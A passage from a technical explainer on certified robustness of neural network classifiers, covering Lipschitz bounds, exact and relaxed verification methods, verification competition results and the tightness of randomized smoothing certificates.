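For the ordinary network, the factors multiply to about 82, nearly all of it from multiplying layer norms. The median certified radius was 0.012 and the median attack radius was 0.97. The split between the factors is uncertain because both constants came from searching for the steepest gradient, which a search can miss. The total is more certain because it depends only on the certified and attack radii, though the attack may have missed smaller adversarial perturbations. For a third network, trained on adversarial examples, the last factor was above 2.4, so even an exact local Lipschitz constant would have left a sizeable gap.

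### The product for a network with 110 layers

The error in the product can grow with every layer, and modern networks have many. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compared local estimates with layer products for ResNet-110, a standard image network with 110 layers, and LiResNet, a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant. The first column gives the standard deviation of the random noise added to the training images.

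| Training noise | ResNet-110, local estimate | ResNet-110, product | LiResNet, local estimate | LiResNet, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ | 22 | 37 |
| 0.12 | 27 | 1.03 × 10¹² | 11 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² | 7.9 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ | 4.8 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ | not given | not given |

For ResNet-110 without noise, the product is 100 million times the local estimate. With a margin of 1, it certifies a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The smallest brightness change in one pixel is 1/255 ≈ 0.004, so the certificate covers no change that an ordinary image file can record. For LiResNet, the product and the local estimate differ by a factor of 1.7 without noise and 1.3 or less with it.

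The product can also move in the wrong direction. Training ResNet-110 with the strongest noise cut the local estimate by a factor of about 60, which suggests a much smoother network, but raised the product more than fivefold. Comparing the two networks by their product certificates would therefore suggest that the noise had done harm.

The factor of 100 million combines two gaps, one between the product and the exact global constant, and one between the global constant and the local constant. Their sizes can't be separated because the exact global constant is unknown, and ResNet-110 may be far steeper elsewhere than near the images. The small network of Tsuzuku and colleagues suggests that the first gap accounts for most of the factor, but that network was much shallower.

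### Why a searched estimate can't certify

The local estimate of 235 can't replace 2.34 × 10¹⁰ in the formula for a certified radius. Delattre and colleagues found their local values by using gradient ascent to look for the steepest change within 0.15 of an input, and such a search can miss the steepest point. A certificate needs a proof that the function is nowhere steeper than L. Because L is in the denominator, a value that is too small makes the radius too large. Delattre and colleagues therefore say that their estimates can't be used to certify anything, and use them only to explain why networks do better than their certificates guarantee.

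A one-dimensional case shows how this goes wrong. Let h(x) = 1 − 100·relu(x), and take the input −0.1. The score is flat around the input, so a gradient search that starts there finds a slope of zero. Using zero as the local constant within distance 0.15 would certify a radius of 0.15. But the score starts to fall steeply at x = 0 and reaches zero at x = 0.01, so the true radius is 0.11 and the certificate is false. A few random starting points would probably find the steep part in one dimension, but in thousands of dimensions it may occupy such a tiny share of the volume that they miss it.

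Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, that the usual algorithm for computing a single layer's spectral norm approaches it from below. Stopping early gives a norm that is slightly too small, so the certified radius is slightly too large. Algorithms that approach the norm from above avoid this problem.

### Training under a constraint

Defenders of the product bound usually reply that it is loose for networks that weren't designed for certification. If every layer has norm 1, the product of the norms is 1 however deep the network is. To achieve this, designers often use orthogonal weight matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. They can add a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality during training, compute the weights by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or use an optimiser that moves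 only among orthogonal matrices.

Limiting the norms isn't enough, though. Dividing all the weights of the constant network by √2 gives

f(x) = 1 + ½·relu(x) − ½·relu(x),

in which both layers have norm 1. The certified radius is now 1, but the true radius is still infinite. The bound gets tight only if the network actually uses the slope it is allowed, and training has to bring that about. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to every score except the correct one during training. The network then gets an example right only if its margin exceeds that amount, which means a certified radius above c. With L held down, the network can only achieve large margins by letting its scores change quickly between the classes. In their small network this brought the overall gap between certified radius and attack radius down to a median factor of 1.72.

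The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. The function |x| never has a slope steeper than 1, but writing it as relu(x) + relu(−x) gives layer norms that multiply to 2. Applying the absolute value directly gives a bound of exactly 1. Many constrained networks therefore replace relu with absolute values or functions that sort their inputs.

Brau and colleagues explain that, for two classes, the certificate is exact when the score equals the signed distance to the decision boundary. The gradient of such a score has length 1 almost everywhere. The simplest example is a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1. Wherever the gradient is shorter than 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate underestimates the distance to the boundary.

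Brau and colleagues also compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image, and the results show why we can't judge robustness from a margin without knowing how fast it can shrink. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

Lipschitz certificates can be conservative even for constrained networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network on SVHN's photographed house numbers, and could certify radii above 0.029 for just over half the test images. Under an attack of size 0.5, about 17 times larger, the network still classified 55% of the images correctly. The attack made 100 steps from a single starting point, so a stronger one would probably have found more errors, but the attack's weakness is unlikely to account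 for a factor of 17. In Voráček and Hein's comparison on MNIST, the gaps were also sizeable for GloRob and OrthConv, which both rely on Lipschitz bounds.

The constraint also excludes some architectures, including standard transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

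### The cost in accuracy

On SVHN, Lipschitz-margin training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 98.3% to 96.4%, but raised accuracy under attacks of size 0.2 from 72.4% to 86.9%, and under attacks of size 1.0 from 2.0% to 17.7%. When Tsuzuku and colleagues changed the architecture and raised the median certified radius above 0.08, accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 86%. If c is large enough, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

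Researchers disagree about why Lipschitz constraints reduce performance. Lai and colleagues argue that a constraint limits how complex a function the network can represent, which makes it harder to fit the training data with large margins. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, attribute the problem mostly to a shortage of data. They report that constrained architectures can fit their training images robustly but do less well on new ones.

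Prach and Lampert also prove that too little training data can by itself cause low robust accuracy. In their construction, each input has many large features and one tiny one. The tiny feature determines the class, so an ordinary learner can reach perfect accuracy using it alone, but an adversary can erase it with a tiny perturbation. The large features also determine the class, but through an arbitrary rule that can be learned only by seeing a substantial share of all their combinations. For any number of training examples, the construction can include enough features that every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

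Recent experiments give some support to both sides. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained constrained networks of up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, even though ordinary accuracy rose. Adding artificially generated training images raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%, so the obstacle there was clearly a shortage of data. On 400 classes of ImageNet, which have far more images, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, so capacity evidently matters once there is enough data.

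### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the certified accuracy, in percent, of BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) and LipNeXt (Hu et al., 2026). Radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm (36/255 is about 0.14).

| Data set and radius | BRONet, no perturbation | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, no perturbation | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
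| CIFAR-10, 72/255 | 87.2 | 67.4 | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 87.2 | 54.5 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | not given | not given | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt is much larger than BRONet, with 512 million parameters against 68 million on CIFAR-10 and two billion against 86 million on ImageNet. Both networks trained on generated as well as real images for CIFAR-10, but only BRONet did for ImageNet. The last row is for a separate LipNeXt model trained for the larger radius, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points.

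Hu and colleagues do not report LipNeXt's accuracy under attack, so the gap between its certified and robust accuracy is unknown. The published figures still bound this gap, because robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy without any perturbation. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's robust accuracy is between 81.7% and 92.7% at radius 36/255, and between 55.8% and 92.7% at radius 108/255. On ImageNet, it is between 22.4% and 41.0% at radius 1.

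## Small networks whose true radius can be computed

A Lipschitz constant describes a whole network by its steepest slope. A network whose only nonlinear parts are relu units can be analyzed much more precisely, because it consists of linear pieces. Each unit is either on, passing a positive input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. When every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and its lowest score within a region is easy to compute. Exact verification covers every combination of states that can occur within distance r of an input to determine whether any perturbation up to that size changes the prediction. Repeating the check for different values of r gives the true radius.

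Exact analysis of the constant function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 + relu(x) − relu(x), needs only two cases on the interval [−r, r]. If x ≤ 0, both units are off and the score is 1, and if x > 0, both are on and the score is 1 + x − x = 1. This certifies every radius r, while the product of the layer norms certified only a radius of 1/2.

### Why the cost depends on undecided units

A verifier starts by bounding the input of each unit over the region. If the lower bound l is at least 0, the unit is on throughout the region, and if the upper bound u is at most 0, it is off throughout. Units with l below 0 and u above 0 are undecided. With k undecided units, the verifier has up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations to rule out, about a million for 20 units and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300.

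Satisfiability solvers determine whether any input in the region gets a different class. They assume a state for one unit after another, check whether the resulting linear equations still have a solution, and backtrack when they don't. Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, could take several hours to find the true radius at one input of a network with 300 units.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice in numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided unit, with input z and output y, an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1, and impose

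y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. A general-purpose solver then searches for the nearest input that changes the prediction. On small MNIST networks, this method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

Branch and bound, which mixed-integer solvers also use, avoids listing all the combinations. The verifier computes a quick lower bound on the margin between the predicted class and its rivals. If the bound is positive, the input is safe. Otherwise the verifier picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each. A positive bound settles a case and every combination in it. If time runs out first, the input remains undecided, so a complete method with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one.

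Tjeng and colleagues measured how long this takes for MNIST networks and ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1.

| Network and training | Relu units | Undecided units, mean | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Small convolutional, linear bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| One hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
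| Two hidden layers, adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |

The total number of units is a poor predictor of computation time. The network with 500 units took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064, because most of its units were undecided and the first bounds ruled out none of the nine rival classes. For the small convolutional network trained against a linear bound, more than 95% of the images needed no splitting.

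The number of undecided units also grows with r, because a larger region gives each unit's input a wider range. So for the same image, proving a large radius is usually harder than proving a small one.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic, the bound that needs the least computation, tracks the range of values each number in the network can take. It suits ℓ∞ perturbations, which let each input value xᵢ move independently within [xᵢ − r, xᵢ + r]. The lower bound on a weighted sum uses the low end of each range with a positive weight and the high end of each range with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. The relu function then replaces any negative end with 0, and the same steps repeat in the next layer. If the lower end of the final margin is positive, the prediction can't change.

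For f, the input range [−r, r] gives each unit an output in [0, r]. The score is then in

1 + [0, r] − [0, r] = [1 − r, 1 + r],

which is positive as long as r < 1. The lower end, 1 − r, requires the first unit to output 0 while the second outputs r. No input does this, because both units receive the same x, but interval arithmetic keeps only the two ranges and so treats the units as independent.

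The same thing happens in every layer of a real network, so the ranges tend to widen with depth. The problem remains even when the state of every unit is known. For example, if x is between 1 and 3, both units of f are on, but interval arithmetic still gives 1 + [1, 3] − [1, 3] = [−1, 3].

### The triangle relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps part of the connection between a unit's input and its output. Over the range from l to u, the graph of relu is a bent line, flat up to 0 and rising at slope 1 afterwards. The smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle with three sides:

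y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The mixed-integer constraints also give these inequalities if a can be any number between 0 and 1. Because the inequalities are linear, a solver can quickly find the lowest score they allow, and the true lowest score can't be lower.

In f, both units have l = −r and u = r, so the top side of each triangle is y ≤ (x + r)/2. The lowest score combines the smallest allowed output of the first unit with the largest allowed output of the second:

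1 + max(0, x) − (x + r)/2.

This is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1 − r/2. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies f for every r below 2, twice as far as interval arithmetic, because both outputs now depend on the same x. It is still inexact because at x = 0 it allows the second unit to output r/2, although the unit's real output there is 0.

Solving a linear program for every unit is slow in a large network. Faster methods bound each relu with one line below it and one above. They start from the final score and replace each unit's output with whichever line gives the lower score, then repeat this for each earlier layer until only the network's input remains. This produces a linear function of the input that never exceeds the score, and its minimum over the region can be computed directly.

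The choice of the lower line matters. It can be y ≥ s·z for any slope s between 0 and 1. For f, this gives the lower bound

1 − r/2 + (s − ½)x.

With s = ½ the bound doesn't depend on x, and the method certifies every r below 2. With s = 0 or s = 1, the worst x lies at one end of the interval and the bound drops to 1 − r, no better than interval arithmetic. Current tools adjust these slopes by gradient ascent for each input.

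Splitting the interval once, at 0, removes the rest of the slack. Both units are on in [0, r] and off in [−r, 0], so the relaxation gives a score of exactly 1 in each half.

The other example from the previous section, g(x) = 1 − relu(x) + 0.9·relu(x − 0.5), has a finite true radius. At the input x = 0, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Certified radius for f | Certified radius for g |
|---|---|---|
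| Product of layer norms | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle relaxation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Exact analysis | no limit | 5.5 |

For g, the triangle relaxation fails at r = 1.5 because it allows the first unit to output 1 at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0.5. Exact analysis splits the line at the two bends, 0 and 0.5, and computes the score on each piece to find that it reaches zero at 5.5.

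### Slack measured against exact results

Exact verification can measure the slack in a certified radius directly, without using an attack to approximate the true radius. Tjeng and colleagues did this for 100 MNIST images and ordinarily trained networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units each. They computed the smallest perturbation that led to a chosen wrong class and compared it with the bounds from four incomplete methods. Under the ℓ∞ norm, even the best of these bounds was on average less than half the exact value. The gap was wider for the deeper network.

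They also computed exact robust accuracy over the whole MNIST test set for two networks, which took about ten hours per network on eight processors. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on adversarial examples. The other was the small convolutional network, which they also trained and tested at larger perturbation sizes. The table gives percentages of test images. Observed accuracy is the accuracy under projected gradient descent, a gradient attack that keeps the perturbation within the allowed size.

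| Network | ℓ∞ size | Certified by earlier methods | Robust accuracy | Observed accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.1 | 84.6 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 82.5 | 89.3 | 90.5 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 65.0 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 37.5 | 51.0 | 60.8 |

In every row, most of the difference between certified and observed accuracy came from the certificates being conservative. The attack overestimated true accuracy by less than one percentage point at size 0.1 but by almost ten at 0.4, where comparing the certificates with the attack alone would have considerably overstated their slack. The attack missed adversarial examples mostly on images whose true radius was only slightly smaller than the size being tested.

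These results date from 2017 to 2019 and concern networks that are tiny by current standards. They do show that, for these networks, the certificates failed to certify many images that no perturbation of the stated size could cause the network to misclassify.

### A limit for triangle-based methods

The triangle relaxation can't certify f beyond r = 2, even with faster computers. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this for all methods that replace each relu by a convex region depending only on the range of that unit's input. These include interval arithmetic and the fast methods that use one line above and one below. None of them can certify more than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every unit, with the ranges l and u computed by the same kind of program. The same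 limit applies to methods that work on the dual problem, which approaches the same minimum from below.

Salman and colleagues computed the limit to find out whether it matters in practice. This required solving two linear programs for each unit, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results on the MNIST test set for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. It gives a range for robust accuracy where exact verification timed out after one hour on some images.

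| Training | ℓ∞ size | No perturbation | Fast linear bound | Best triangle bound | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 97.95 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33 to 79.57 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 96.67 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 to 83.75 |
| Linear bound | 0.1 | 95.91 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 |
| Linear bound | 0.3 | 60.78 | 33.15 | 39.83 | 40.15 |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the enormous computation raised certified accuracy by about 10 percentage points but left it at least 27 points below robust accuracy. A better method of computing triangle bounds could not have closed that gap.

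The study's smaller comparison of certified and attack radii also covered ten CIFAR-10 images, where the certified radii were 1.5 to 2 times smaller.

A method can pass the limit by using the range of each value that feeds into a unit, whereas the triangle uses only the range of their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation of single units this way, and its fast version certified more than the best possible triangle-based method. This would not help with f, because each of its units has only one input and the triangle is already the smallest convex region. A proof for f has to consider both units together or split the interval.

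### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verification tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In each case, a tool must either prove that a network has a stated property throughout a region of inputs or produce a counterexample. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools.

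α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or about 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The share of cases decided varies a lot from one set to another.

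| Set of cases | Parameters per network | Cases | Average time limit | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| CORA, small images | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 30 s | 84% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| Challenging Certified Training, photographs | not given | 60 | 360 s | 63% |

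The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 ReLU units, and Reluplex once took hours on networks of that size. Three tools now decide every ACAS Xu case in under two minutes. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its cases allow changes to only one pixel.

These percentages don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a randomly chosen image. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that a fast linear bound can certify, and the last set deliberately includes cases that α,β-CROWN failed to decide within 1,000 seconds. The overall 94% also depends on how many cases each set contributes, and almost a third come from one set of small text classifiers.

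The competition results show roughly how much splitting adds. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple runs an attack, then computes linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the case. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while the three best tools proved all 139.

The true radius can also be hard to prove because of how a network represents a function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more undecided units. The true radius stays the same at every input, but proving it takes longer. The function f is a small example, since it is the constant 1 with two undecided units added.

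### Training a network to fit the bound

For each image, certified training computes a lower bound on the margin within distance r and adjusts the weights to raise it. The optimiser can do this by making the network more robust or by bringing the bound closer to the true worst margin. Any gap between the two increases the training loss, so training tends to remove it.

A variant of f makes the second effect visible. Let

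f(x) = 1 + c·relu(x) − c·relu(x),

where c is a positive weight. The function is 1 for every c, so neither ordinary images nor adversarial examples give the optimiser any reason to change c. The interval bound is 1 − cr, which improves as c shrinks. Training against this bound therefore pushes c towards 0, where the bound is exact, although the classifier's behaviour never changes.

In real networks, much of the effect comes from undecided units. The triangle shrinks to the exact line when a unit is certainly on or off, so a network with few undecided units has little slack under a linear relaxation. In Tjeng and colleagues' timing experiment, two networks had 4,804 units each. On average, 121 units were undecided in the network trained against a linear bound, compared with 546 in the one trained on adversarial examples.

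The good fit holds only for the bound and perturbation size used in training. For the network trained at size 0.1, the number of undecided units rose sharply once the allowed perturbation exceeded 0.102. A certificate that is nearly exact at the training size can therefore become loose just beyond it. Tjeng and colleagues also found that incomplete methods give weak bounds on networks that were not optimised for them.

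Training against a linear bound lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network with two hidden layers of 100 units got 97.95% of the MNIST test images right. Training the network against the bound reduced this to 95.91% at perturbation size 0.1, 84.28% at 0.2 and 60.78% at 0.3. A larger network loses less accuracy. The small convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues, trained at 0.3, still got 88.60% right. A network with little slack can still be a poor classifier. On CIFAR-10, Tjeng and colleagues verified a network with 107,496 units at size 8/255 and hit the time limit on only 0.31% of the images, but that network classified just 27% of the unperturbed images correctly.

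Setting small weights to zero can remove some slack with almost no loss of accuracy. In the network with 500 units, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second. Accuracy without perturbation fell from 95.82% to 95.78%, while certified accuracy at size 0.1 rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The share of images for which they found an adversarial example also rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%. Certified accuracy improved because the verifier reached its time limit on only 3% of the images, down from 16%.

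Networks from 2026 still show a trade-off. Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a method based on interval bounds, and verified with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images each. The certified accuracy plus the share of images whose verification timed out after 1,000 seconds is an upper limit on robust accuracy. The table gives the percentages for the four CIFAR-10 networks.

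| Network | ℓ∞ size | No perturbation | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |

At perturbation size 8/255, exact verification leaves just over one percentage point of uncertainty, but accuracy on unperturbed images is below 58%. At 2/255, the networks are far more accurate but harder to verify. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the other network's, but it may be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on one image in seven.

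## Randomized smoothing: a radius that is tight only for the worst classifier

Unlike exact verifiers and linear bounds, randomized smoothing uses only a network's predictions, so it works with any classifier. However, the guarantee applies to a new classifier built from the original one, and the proof must account for every original classifier that could have produced the same predictions.

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from the original classifier f, called the base classifier. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return for x + ε, where ε is noise whose coordinates are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. We call this class A and its probability pA, and we write pB for the probability of the second most likely class. In practice, users estimate these probabilities from random samples, but for now we assume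 that we know them exactly.

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation of ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 1, the radius is 1.28 when pA = 0.9 and 2.33 when pA = 0.99.

Knowing pB gives a larger certified radius when many classes share the remaining probability. Suppose σ = 1, pA = 0.6 and no other class has probability above 0.05. The radius is then (0.25 + 1.64)/2 ≈ 0.95. If we know only pA, we have to allow for one other class having all of the remaining 0.4, and the radius drops to 0.25.

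### The worst base classifier has a flat boundary

The proof for two classes starts with a fixed perturbation δ of size r. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. Given that f returns A on a share pA of the first cloud, we want to find the smallest share of the second cloud on which f could return A.

At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

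exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. A worst-case f gives A as little of the second cloud as possible by returning A where the ratio is low and B where it is high. The region for A is therefore a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), with its boundary perpendicular to δ.

No other region for A with at least the same probability in the first cloud has less probability in the second. A region that leaves out part of the half-space must include points beyond the boundary with at least as much probability in the first cloud as the part left out. The ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's is higher at those points, so they have more probability in the second cloud than the part left out. This argument is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

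For the half-space to hold a share pA of the first cloud, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The centre of the second cloud is closer to the boundary by r, so A's share of that cloud is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

This is above one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which completes the proof. With more than two classes, the same argument gives the smallest possible share for A and the largest possible share for B at each distance, and R is the distance at which these are equal.

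The formula takes the probability of a flip and calculates how far away a flat boundary would have to be to produce it. This reverses the earlier calculation for a linear classifier under random noise, which found that probability from the distance to the boundary.

### What tightness means here

A second theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that pA and pB alone cannot certify a radius larger than R. For any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same pA and pB, but its smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. With two classes, this is the half-space classifier from the proof.

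The theorem shows that for each perturbation δ beyond the certified radius, some classifier with the same pA and pB fails on δ. A network being certified is already fixed, and the theorem doesn't imply that any perturbation changes its prediction. Even the half-space classifier that fails on δ is safe against perturbations of any size in the opposite direction. The certified region is a ball only because pA and pB don't determine which side of the input the boundary is on.

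With two classes, R equals the true radius of g only if f returns A on a half-space (apart from a set with zero probability). Any other region for A still contains more than half of the cloud after the input moves a distance R in any direction, so the true radius is larger. This is the case for every base classifier with a curved boundary or more than one boundary, even when the probabilities are exact.

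For a linear base classifier there is none. If f returns the sign of w·x + b, the noise changes the score by a normal random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The more likely sign is the sign of the score without noise, so g and f make the same predictions, and

pA = Φ(|w·x + b|/(σ‖w‖)).

Putting this into σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which is the exact distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input (3, 4), that distance was 4. Noise with σ = 2 gives pA = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977 and R = 2 × 2 = 4. Noise with σ = 4 gives pA = Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, and R is again 4.

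### An interval that smoothing removes

The slack can also be infinite, meaning that the certified radius R is finite but no perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the base classifier returns B between 1 and 2 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1 and x = 0, the probability of B is Φ(2) − Φ(1) ≈ 0.136, so pA ≈ 0.864 and R ≈ 1.10.

In the worst case the proof allows, B occupies everything to the right of 1.10, a region that also has probability 0.136 at x = 0. The table compares this worst case with the actual classifier as the input moves right.

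| Input | Probability of B, actual classifier | Probability of B, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.461 |
| 1.5 | 0.383 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.971 |

In the worst case, the probability of B passes one half at a distance of 1.10. For the actual classifier, that probability rises to at most 0.383, when the input is in the middle of the interval, and then falls as more of the noisy samples land beyond 2. Since it never reaches one half, the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

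Cohen and colleagues point out that, for any base classifier, the score Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance as the input moves. R is therefore also a Lipschitz certificate for this score, with the same kind of slack. In the example, the score starts at 1.10 and falls at a rate of 0.86, below the limit of 1. It then flattens, reaches its minimum of 0.30 at x = 1.5, and rises again.

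The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier switches to B at x = 1, inside the certified radius of 1.10. The infinite radius also has a drawback: if the inputs between 1 and 2 belong to class B, the smoothed classifier gets all of them wrong. Accuracy can also fall on real images as σ increases. Cohen and colleagues report that the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

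Less noise makes the certificate almost exact in this example. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier does return B in the middle of the interval. The certified radius at x = 0 is 1.00 and the true radius is 1.03. They are close because the noise rarely reaches past the far end of the interval, so the result is almost the same as if B extended forever. The gap between the two radii therefore depends on the noise level as well as on the base classifier.

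### One probability, four different radii

Many base classifiers share the same pA at an input but have very different true radii. The table gives four two-class examples with σ = 1 and pA = 0.864, so R is 1.10 in each. The gradient is the rate at which pA changes as the input moves.

| Where the base classifier returns B | Size of the gradient | Radius from pA | Radius from pA and gradient | True radius |
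|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 1.10 on one side | 0.218 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Between 1 and 2 on one side | 0.188 | 1.10 | 1.13 | no limit |
| Beyond 1.49 on both sides | 0 | 1.10 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| More than 28.8 from the input, in 784 dimensions | 0 | 1.10 | 1.49 | about 6.7 |

In the last example, B surrounds the input in every direction. A noise vector in 784 dimensions with σ = 1 has a length close to √784 = 28, so most noisy copies stay within 28.8 of the input. When the input moves a distance r from the centre, the typical distance of the noisy copies from the centre grows only to √(784 + r²), because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the move. At r = 1.10 this is 28.02, which hardly changes the vote. The typical distance reaches 28.8 only at about r = 6.7, six times the certified radius.

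If pA stays fixed, the true radius in this example grows roughly with the fourth root of the dimension, while R stays constant. The example shows how large the slack can be in high dimensions when the boundary curves around the input, but the factor of six doesn't predict the slack for real networks, because their boundaries aren't perfectly spherical.

### Adding the gradient

To prove a larger radius for a given classifier, we need to know more about it than pA and pB. The gradient of pA is a natural addition because we can estimate it from the same noisy copies. Two groups independently derived the same certificate from the gradient, in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) and *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020).

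A half-space produces the steepest gradient that a given pA allows. If the measured gradient is smaller, the base classifier can't be a half-space, and the proof can exclude that worst case. The new worst case is a slice between two parallel flat boundaries, with A inside and B on both sides. Let the boundaries lie at distances aσ and bσ from the input, with a the smaller of the two, and let φ be the standard normal density. The slice has to match both measurements:

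Φ(a) + Φ(b) − 1 = pA,

φ(a) − φ(b) = σ × (size of the gradient).

Moving the input tσ towards the nearer boundary changes the probability of A to Φ(a − t) + Φ(b + t) − 1. The certified radius is the distance tσ at which this probability equals one half.

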